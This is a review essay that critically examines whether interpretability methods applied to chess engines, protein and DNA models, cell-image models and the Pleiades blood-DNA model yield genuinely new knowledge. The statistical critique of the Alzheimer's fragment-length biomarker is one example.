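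The experiment with artificial students did have such a control, but its results suggest that the students learned more than the concepts. Students trained on prototypes improved more than the control students even when tested on random positions, so the prototypes may just be unusually instructive. To separate learning a concept from general improvement in people, researchers could teach each player one concept and then test them on both that concept and one they hadn't seen.

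The scoring is also a problem because the preprint's puzzles were not filtered to exclude those in which another move was nearly as good as AlphaZero's, so a player could find a strong move and get no credit. AlphaZero's choice is also not always the same from one training run to another. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, and found that two gave about 90% of their probability to one reply and two gave 86–89% to another. Many people consider these replies equally good, so a grandmaster who disagreed with a particular run would not necessarily have played worse.

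The players may therefore have matched AlphaZero more often because they had learned its preferences as well as its knowledge. Researchers could use another strong engine to measure how much each answer improved or damaged the player's position. Schut and colleagues did not release the individual answers, citing the players' privacy, so outsiders can't do this for the existing study.

### Whether the concepts were new

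The novelty filter compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games, and doesn't measure what chess players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it, because it takes too long to calculate in a timed game or because a simpler plan is good enough to beat a human opponent. Such an idea would be rare in human games, so it could pass the filter even though grandmasters understand it.

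The filter may also favour AlphaZero's games because Schut and colleagues derived the concept vectors from positions in those games. Such vectors should be better at rebuilding those positions, whether or not the concepts are new to people. A fairer comparison would also extract concepts from human games and check that the filter rejects them.

Schut and colleagues also found evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. Using 17,184 positions, they counted how many independent directions the activations occupied for AlphaZero's games and for human games. In the two layers they searched, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 and 6,771 directions, against 7,857 and 6,544 for human games. Those differences are only about 5% and 3%, and an additional direction could reflect strange positions that people avoid for good reasons rather than a useful idea.

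The players' reactions are more persuasive. They called some of the ideas new or unnatural, and said that one was hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. But they had also found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, and most elements of the ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, were already familiar. The new part may be that AlphaZero combines them even when this goes against human principles, for instance by giving up material while its own king looks exposed.

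### Whether the internals were needed

The grandmasters saw only positions, moves and calculated lines, all of which a chess program can supply without anyone examining its internals. The researchers used the concept vectors only to help choose and group the puzzles.

Players have long learned from chess engines by studying their games. They noticed, for example, that AlphaZero often advances a pawn on the edge of the board to restrict the enemy king, and *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about its play, analysed such habits. To show that AlphaZero's internals add something to what players can learn this way, researchers would need to compare lessons chosen with concept vectors against lessons chosen without them. For the lessons without vectors, Schut and colleagues could have used puzzles on which their two versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

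*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes BinProp, a method that finds motifs using only an engine's evaluations, not its internals. Press and Golubev took 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as good for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as bad. A language model proposes a motif, written as a short program that returns true or false for any position. For example, a motif might be that the player to move is ahead in material, which is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The language model then gets the result and tries again, for 100 rounds.

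To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp looks for motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. Press and Golubev then test these motifs on positions not used to choose them. Some of these positions come after the better move, some after the worse one, and some after the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

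With the language model Claude Fable 5, BinProp scored 0.296, compared with 0.031 when the model proposed explanations directly. An earlier method scored 0.051. It uses probes on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to rank 21 human-named concepts, then gives the top five to a language model. This method reads a network's internals, yet it did much worse than BinProp, which ignores them. But the probes could find only concepts that people had already named, and the commentary could lose content when translated into code for scoring, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a method like Schut and colleagues' could do.

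The scores are also low in absolute terms. Each score depends on the worst of three groups, so a rule that is true of every position gets zero, and one that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35. BinProp's motifs are much better than direct explanations, but they don't reliably pick out the positions they are supposed to explain. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so this preference might be due to chance.

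BinProp can find useful motifs, but Press and Golubev did not test whether these were new to people. Many are staples of chess teaching, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or a dangerous passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). This isn't surprising, since the language models that propose the motifs learned about chess from human writing. BinProp also works for Go, where it found motifs that would be familiar to players, such as estimating territory from nearby stones and counting groups in danger of capture.

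*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (2026) found that Leela's activations contain much information that a short summary leaves out. Harini, Singh and colleagues connected a language model to Leela in two ways. One version received Leela's top moves as text, with a probability and a value for each. The other, LLAMIA, also received activations from Leela's second-to-last layer, which a small network converted into 32 inputs that the language model could process like words. These two versions had the same language model and training. A third version received an encoding of the board that did not come from Leela.

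| Task | Board encoding | Leela's moves as text | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves (% correct) | 39 | 45 | 53 |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by interest (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Game commentary (graded from 0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

LLAMIA's advantage was largest at predicting which puzzles people find interesting, where the text was no more useful than the board encoding. Shuffling the activations removed most of its advantage, so the improvement came mostly from their content rather than from having 32 extra inputs. Harini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with KataGo, a strong Go engine. The language model predicted the moves of human players at given ranks, and adding activations improved its accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

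This is good evidence that activations contain useful information missing from a list of top moves, but it doesn't show that the information exists only in the activations. Leela computes a probability for every legal move, and the text included only the leading ones. Harini and colleagues suggest that how interesting a puzzle is depends on how probabilities and values vary across the candidate moves, and Leela can output both. Including the full list in the text might have closed some of the gap.

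In LLAMIA, one network reads another's activations, so people don't have to understand them and receive only the language model's commentary. In 180 comparisons, experienced players preferred LLAMIA's commentary to the text-only version's 72% of the time, and they saw a bigger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. Commentary like this might teach players something, but Harini and colleagues did not test whether reading it improved anyone's play.

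### Looking ahead inside the network

A list of moves can't show how the network chose them. Leela's network plays at grandmaster level even without search, so if it accounts for the opponent's replies, it must do so in a single pass through its layers.

McGrath and colleagues found early hints of this in AlphaZero. They examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score for White was much higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's activations seemed to reflect the capture before it happened. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to include such captures, because the engine's search plays exchanges out before evaluating the result. A probe for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move also kept improving through the later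 layers, long after accuracy for most concepts had levelled off.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported further signs of look-ahead in Leela, focusing on specific attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between squares. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through the whole network. They trained sparse replacements for its components, which reproduce what each component does using only a few features at a time. They then removed features one by one, measured how the probability of a move changed, and linked the features that mattered into a pathway from the board to the move.

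They also wrote rules for what some features seemed to detect and checked them against real positions. One early feature was active on the opponent's knights and nowhere else. More complicated features were harder to describe with a rule. One seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. Its rule held for 67% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10% of the squares that fit the rule.

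In the position that Lin and colleagues study most closely, White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a different check, a capture by a pawn. In the pathway for the checkmate, some features carried information about the bishop that supports the queen, and others tracked the squares that Black's rook defends. The network therefore represented both an attack and a possible defence, though it could do this from the current position without representing any future one.

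Lin and colleagues trace the network's hesitation to features that exaggerate the defensive importance of another pawn. This is only one position, and searching one move ahead would find the checkmate. But a researcher looking for unfamiliar ideas in Leela could easily have found these features, and a student taught them would have learned one of the network's mistakes.

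## Sparse features in protein, genome and cell-image models

Biologists have spent decades recording what particular stretches of protein and DNA do, and researchers can compare a network's features with those records. This is a good way to check that a feature means something. It is less useful for discovery, because a feature that matches nothing in a database might reflect new biology, known biology that the database lacks, or noise.

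### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into n feature strengths, each of which is zero or positive:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds these directions up to approximate the original activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts both halves, over millions of activations, to reduce a loss:

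loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for switching features on, and λ sets its size. The directions need a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

For example, suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses the single feature.

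Some researchers use a TopK SAE, which replaces the penalty with a limit. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so its loss is just the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses k and the dictionary size n. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on the protein model ESM-2. They found more features that respond to a single family of proteins when k was smaller or the dictionary was larger.

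### Matching features to known biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learned by filling in amino acids missing from the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and 8 million weights. Each layer computes 320 numbers for every amino acid, and their SAEs expanded these into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have reviewed.

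A feature counts as "on" at an amino acid if its strength passes a threshold. Its precision is the share of the places where it is on that lie inside an annotated region. Its recall would normally be the share of annotated amino acids where it is on, but that penalises features for being specific. One feature is on at just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a group of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the 45 examples tested, both positions always lay inside the annotated region, so the precision was 1. But these regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so the recall was only 0.011. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, which here would be about 0.02:

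F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by region, counting a region as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 score to 1.

Most matches are less exact. Suppose a feature is on at 100 amino acids, 60 of them inside zinc fingers (small folds that a zinc atom holds together), and it is on in 30 of the 40 zinc fingers in the data. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. Simon and Zou required an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins, so this feature would count as a match if it scored this well on both.

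They ran the same analysis on the 320 original numbers, which they call neurons, and on an SAE trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

| Units | Number per layer | Most matches in any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE features, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE produced 55 times as many matches as the neurons, but it also had 32 times as many candidates. In the best layers, about 25% of features matched a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. The wider range of concepts matched by its features is better evidence for the SAE, although having more candidates also gave it more chances to match each concept.

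The shuffled network had hundreds of features for individual kinds of amino acid, but none for anything more complicated. On this test, protein models resemble chess models more than language models. The revised abstract of *InterPLM* also reports that a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights captures substantially more concepts than the small one.

Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of these features. The protein collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. They took a short sequence with one glycine, hid the amino acid three places after it, and strengthened a feature for this repeating pattern at the glycine only. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to any glycine did not have this effect. The model therefore uses the repeat feature, though the pattern was already well known to biochemists.

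### Labels missing from the database

All the matches are rediscoveries, because the score measures agreement with a database. New claims are more likely to come from cases where a feature is active but the database has no label. There could be many such cases, because databases are incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex cells had only about 350 entries in 2025.

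One of Simon and Zou's features activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif that a large group of enzymes share. It was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but they found the motif listed for that protein in another database, InterPro. A second feature led them to a missing label for peptidase S1, a region found in many enzymes that cut proteins, and other databases already had that label too.

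The features were right in both cases, but the labels were missing only from Swiss-Prot. An outside review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, raises the question of whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the missing Nudix label anyway.

A third feature is active next to the sites where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no labelled binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the labels on one protein to propose sites on others. They say these proposals still need validation.

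On average across the layers, more than 80% of the features match no Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. This shows that many features respond consistently to something people can describe. It is weaker evidence that ESM-2 learned these features, since Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights did well on a similar test.

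### From a prediction back to a mechanism

Adams and colleagues looked for the function of features in another way. They trained linear probes to predict a property of a protein from its SAE features, then examined the features with the largest weights. If biologists already know what causes the property, at least one of these features should correspond to the cause.

It often did. For proteins that end up in the cell's nucleus, one of the top features responded to a known signal, made of two clusters of particular amino acids separated by a gap of variable length. The cell's transport machinery recognises this signal. Adams and colleagues argue that if such signals had been unknown, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis.

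But the same procedure would also have produced some poor hypotheses. In an early layer, the top feature for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, responded to one end of the protein chain. Many proteins are disordered there, but being at the end doesn't explain why a region is disordered. A biologist who knew neither pattern would need an experiment to find out which one was an address label and which was a coincidence of position.

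The features that went beyond known biology remained unexplained or untested. One helps predict which human proteins will fail to be produced in hamster cells, which drug makers use to manufacture proteins. It responds to a site that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and Adams and colleagues suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the cell's metabolism. Another feature helps predict which proteins sit in membranes and responds to long runs of the amino acid alanine. Adams and colleagues don't know why, but say it could reflect biased data, a flaw in the SAE or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism, and they leave laboratory tests as the next step. Similarly, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* recovers known reasons why some small antibodies withstand heat, and proposes further amino acids that may contribute.

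Laboratory measurements support some features as a group. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with experiments that make many single changes to a protein and measure how well each version works. The more positions at which a mutation switched off a feature, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory, even though the SAE had not trained on these measurements. The features in this test had already been matched to known annotations, so the result shows that they track something real but does not reveal a new mechanism.

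### Genes, viruses and species in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, trained to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) trained an SAE on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the model's smaller version, because that layer's features looked the most interesting on first inspection. The SAE used a variant of TopK that keeps the k × B largest feature strengths across a batch of B positions, so some positions can use more features than others.

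Some Evo 2 features responded to DNA that codes for proteins, to the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, or to DNA that codes for RNA molecules that help build proteins. Others corresponded to helices and sheets in the encoded proteins, although Evo 2 receives only DNA. One responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes.

These are all known kinds of biological structure, but individual prophages often go unnoticed, so researchers could use a reliable prophage feature to find new ones. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it activated cleanly inside the prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to other regions.

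They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature therefore works on many genomes that Goodfire did not choose, but a biologist looking for prophages would do better with the conventional tool.

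Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were not on the reference list. They checked each region for viral genes and rated 22 as likely viruses. These 22 are new claims with some support from outside the models. But the regions were selected because models agreed on them, so they are little evidence for the SAE in particular.

Laboratories have tested Evo 2's designs more directly. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update on the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with Evo 2 multiplied and stopped the growth of their target bacteria. This shows that the model can generate working genomes, but doesn't test interpretations of its features.

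Goodfire also found in 2025 that Evo 2's activations reflect how closely species are related. Its researchers averaged the model's activations over samples of each species' DNA, which gave one point per species. These points lay near a curved surface, and distances along it tracked the lengths of the branches between species on the evolutionary tree.

Biologists had already worked out the tree, so this too was a rediscovery. It is unclear whether the surface reflects ancestry itself. Averaging makes it harder to match two species by comparing the same gene, but it preserves genome-wide statistics, such as how often the letters G and C occur. Close relatives tend to have similar statistics. Researchers could separate the two explanations by finding distant relatives whose genomes have a similar composition. If those species are close together on the surface, the surface probably reflects composition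 more than ancestry.

### Predicting which variants cause disease

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) applies Evo 2 to the 4.2 million human genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database. Doctors don't know whether roughly 2 million of these variants matter for health. Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic on the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which gives each variant a disease score and an explanation.

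EVEE uses probes trained on labelled examples, not an SAE. The main probe compares Evo 2's activations for the normal DNA with those for the variant and predicts whether the change causes disease. On 839,000 single-letter variants, its AUROC was 0.997, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen harmful variant a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not trained on.

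Part of this success may come from recognising the type of change. Changes that cut a protein short are usually harmful, and changes that leave it the same are usually harmless, so a probe can rank many pairs correctly from the type alone. The Arc Institute describes a study of farm animals in which Evo 2's AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.844 when researchers matched the variants by type. Goodfire reports that its probe also beats other methods across the different types of change, which is better evidence than the overall score.

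Goodfire trained further probes to recognise known elements, such as the sites where cells cut and rejoin RNA. EVEE records how much a variant changes each probe's output, and a language model uses these changes and information about the gene to write an explanation. Another language model graded explanations of 154 well-studied variants, giving them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations based only on basic information about the variant. However, the disease probe and the other probes make their predictions separately, so an explanation could be biologically correct without giving the reason for the disease score.

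Probes need concepts that people have already named, so EVEE's new claims are about individual variants, especially the 2 million whose effects are uncertain. Goodfire says the disease probe also transfers to laboratory measurements of mutations in four genes, including BRCA1, which is linked to breast cancer. This supports the probe in general, but each explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

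### Features in images of cells

Biologists have fewer expectations about what a network might learn from microscope images of cells. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2025), Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues extracted features from models trained on such images. They rescaled the activations using control cells, then applied their own dictionary learning method.

The rescaling, called whitening, makes the controls vary equally in every direction. Suppose the controls vary by 10 units in one direction because of differences in brightness, and by 0.5 units in another. If switching off a gene moves the activations by 1 unit in each direction, the shift is a tenth of the normal variation in the first direction and twice the normal variation in the second. After whitening, the second shift is 20 times as large as the first, so a dictionary is more likely to pick it up.

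The features recovered cell types and genetic perturbations (which gene the experimenters had altered). Unlike most database annotations, perturbation labels record something that people did to the cells, so if a feature is on in cells with an altered gene but not in otherwise similar controls, the alteration probably caused the difference. The evidence for this cause comes from the experiment, though, and the experimenters knew which genes they had altered. Donhauser and colleagues also found subtle changes in cell shape, and they present the method as a promising direction for discovery.

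### Neurons or dictionaries

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons, which each compute one number, seemed hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several of them. The three directions in the (3, 4) example shared two numbers in this way. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation.

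Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can study neurons directly. One of his main examples is InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After he made ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

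Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with a single idea and expanded from it during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

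If Cammarata is right, an SAE may replace understandable units with an approximation whose features depend on the researcher's settings. Adams and colleagues' experience with k and dictionary size supports that concern. So does the finding that SAEs recovered only a small share of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on his threshold for weak responses and on what he counts as one thing.

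Studies of proteins, including Simon and Zou's, seem to show the opposite. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025), Gujral, Bafna and colleagues found sparse features easier to interpret than ESM-2's neurons in every dictionary they trained. According to MIT News, they expanded 480 neurons into 20,000 nodes, so that information once spread over several neurons could occupy one node.

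However, Simon and Zou's "neurons" are the numbers that ESM-2 passes from one layer to the next. The language-model research that Cammarata disputes was about the neurons inside each layer, which ESM-2 also has. A network can use any mixture of the numbers passed between layers, so there is little reason to expect each number to have its own meaning. The comparison shows that SAE features are easier to interpret than these numbers, but the neurons inside the layers might also be much easier to interpret.

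Cammarata's evidence, however, comes mainly from images and language, where people can judge whether the things a neuron responds to are related, as "diy" and "do it yourself" are. If a neuron in Evo 2 responded to two stretches of DNA with no known connection, nobody could tell whether they were unrelated or were related in a way that biologists had missed.

A feature can be useful for learning about proteins even if ESM-2 doesn't compute with it, as long as it leads to a claim that laboratory experiments confirm. Researchers could compare SAE features with neurons from inside ESM-2's layers by proposing binding sites from equal numbers of each and testing which proposals are correct.

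## Disease markers found inside medical models

When researchers find a possible sign of disease inside a model, they can check it on patients whose data played no part in finding it. How much they learn depends on the number of patients. Goodfire checked the fragment lengths it found in Pleiades on 25 people, while Google Health used nearly 2,000 to check a sign of dangerous colon cancer that it found with the help of a neural network five years earlier.

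### Fragment lengths in Pleiades

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into fragments. Cells wind their DNA around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 base pairs, or letters of DNA, wrap around the core of each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more. The most common fragments in blood plasma are therefore about 167 base pairs long. Different cell types arrange their nucleosomes differently, so fragment lengths give clues about which cells died.

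The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on tissue DNA and DNA fragments from blood. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Prima Mente kept only the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for these fragments into one list of numbers per region. It then combined those lists into one per person and predicted who had Alzheimer's.

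Goodfire studied the last layer of Pleiades, which supplies the activations for this second network. Goodfire's probes recovered fragment length accurately, but this is weak evidence of what Pleiades learned. Pleiades receives each fragment as a sequence of letters, so the fragment's length is already in the input, and an untrained copy of Pleiades might encode it too.

To find out what the prediction depended on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and scored its features with gradient attribution. In its usual form, this method multiplies a feature's strength by its effect on the output:

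attribution = fᵢ × (change in disease score per unit change in fᵢ)

If a feature has a strength of 4, and raising that strength by 0.01 raises the disease score by 0.002, its attribution is 4 × (0.002 / 0.01) = 0.8. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

This is better evidence than the probes, but gradient attribution only estimates the effect of removing a feature. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* adds that the team removed the dominant signals to look for weaker ones they might be masking, but gives no numbers.

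Goodfire then reduced the activations to three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length traced out a U-shaped curve. The results section of its write-up reports the least curvature near 167 base pairs, but the discussion says curvature peaks at 147 and 167. Goodfire suggests that Pleiades devotes extra capacity to these lengths. But 167 is the most common length in plasma, so a network that learned to predict plasma DNA might represent that length unusually even if it had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

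### Distilling the model to eleven measures

For its small, readable model, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. The measures included the average length and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome's core. Goodfire then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. If a person's average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and they would stay the same if a laboratory process shortened every fragment by five base pairs.

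To choose among the candidates, Goodfire drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, with some people appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. It kept the measures that its procedure selected in at least 90 of the samples. Eleven survived, and they became the inputs to a logistic regression:

p(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁r₁ + … + w₁₁r₁₁))

Here each r is a rank, and b and the weights w are learned during training. The share of very short fragments appeared unusually often among the eleven. Goodfire takes this as support for the idea that disrupted DNA packaging in the disease produces truncated fragments.

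With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some measures will separate patients from controls by chance. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, we would expect about 124 to differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated sampling gives only limited protection, because every sample comes from the same 81 people and a chance difference among them will tend to recur. The small model's performance on those people is therefore poor evidence, which makes its results on other people important.

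It is also unclear how closely the small regression model resembles Pleiades. As Goodfire describes it, the regression learned to separate patients from controls, not to copy Pleiades's predictions. Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people, so Goodfire would need to compare the regression's predictions with Pleiades's for each person.

### What a test on 25 people can show

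Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and laboratories may have handled their samples differently.

The results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure Goodfire also used for its predictions about genetic variants. To calculate one here, we pair every patient with every control and count the pairs in which the patient gets the higher score:

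AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the ties) / all pairs

A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The measure doesn't depend on the cutoff a doctor would choose between a positive and a negative result, so it doesn't show how many people a test would misdiagnose.

| Measures in the model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
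| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Suppose that 12 of the 25 people were patients and 13 were controls, which makes 156 patient-control pairs. An AUROC of 0.78 means that the patient scored higher than the control in about 122 of these pairs. If the patient with the highest score had instead scored below every control, 13 pairs would have flipped, and this one person would have lowered the AUROC by about 0.08, to 0.70.

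The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the model probably does better than chance, but the lower end is only 0.56, which would be of little use to a doctor. The interval for methylation includes both chance performance and performance as good as the fragment-length model's.

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than methylation. The intervals for the two results overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. An interval for the difference itself is a better test. The difference is 0.23, and judging by the widths of the published intervals, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero.

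Both models were tested on the same people, so their errors may be correlated, which would narrow the interval. The correlation would have to be about 0.5 for the interval to exclude zero. Fragment length may well be the better marker, but 25 people are too few to establish that.

The evidence for combining measures is even weaker. Adding methylation and cell types raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. This is a difference of about nine of the 156 pairs, which a single patient could account for. Goodfire would need roughly 330 people, half of them patients, to measure an AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05.

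Goodfire also ran its final classifier on a Parkinson's data set and got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. If this was the classifier with all three kinds of measure, the interval lies entirely below the one for Alzheimer's. The classifier therefore does not seem to detect a general sign of brain disease.

### Blood samples and breakfast

A classifier that had learned a quirk of how one clinic handles blood might also fail on Parkinson's samples from elsewhere. This is a serious possibility because many things besides disease affect DNA fragment lengths. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a 2025 review, lists the collection tube, the preservative, the centrifuge settings and the enzymes that prepare DNA for sequencing.

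Even a meal changes the mix of fragment lengths. The review describes a study of healthy people in which short fragments made up a larger share of the DNA half an hour after eating and a smaller share after two hours. If a clinic drew blood from patients before breakfast and from controls after it, a model could learn to separate the groups by whether they had eaten instead of whether they had the disease.

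Goodfire's ranking step removes any effect that shifts all of a person's regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others, and the meal in that study also changed how much DNA came from different tissues. The OPTIMA result is somewhat reassuring, because a difference in sample handling would have to separate patients from controls in both cohorts. Goodfire says that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

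Poor sample handling can also hide a real signal. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) measured methylation in blood DNA from people with and without the disease. Long DNA left over from sample preparation was a major source of variation, and samples with more of it had higher methylation readings. If the amount of leftover DNA differed between Goodfire's two cohorts, a methylation marker could fail to transfer between them for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's.

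### Whether researchers needed Pleiades

The idea that DNA fragment patterns differ in Alzheimer's predates the analysis of Pleiades. Fragment length was already an established tool in cancer research, and a few researchers had looked at it in Alzheimer's. The 2025 review cites a 2020 conference abstract which reported that patients had less DNA than healthy controls at two typical fragment sizes, about 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire claims that nobody had applied such measures to the disease systematically, which is compatible with a single exploratory abstract.

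A simple comparison would probably have missed the signal. Macías and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2020 abstract, compared fragment sizes in 35 patients and 35 controls. The median was 167 base pairs for patients and 165 for controls, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.451). They also found no single methylation site that differed reliably between the groups after correcting for the number of sites tested.

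Goodfire's measures are more detailed because they compare regions within each person, but anyone with the sequencing data could calculate them without Pleiades. A researcher who put the same 2,478 measures through the same selection procedure would have found the same marker. The cut-offs for short fragments match nucleosome sizes that biologists already knew.

The network helped researchers choose which measures to try first. The same data include many other candidates, such as methylation and the letters where the enzymes cut. Goodfire's researchers call the method "hypothesis triage", which seems right. To find out how much time it saves, someone could give the data from the 81 people to statisticians who know the cancer research but have no access to Pleiades, and see how soon they try fragment length.

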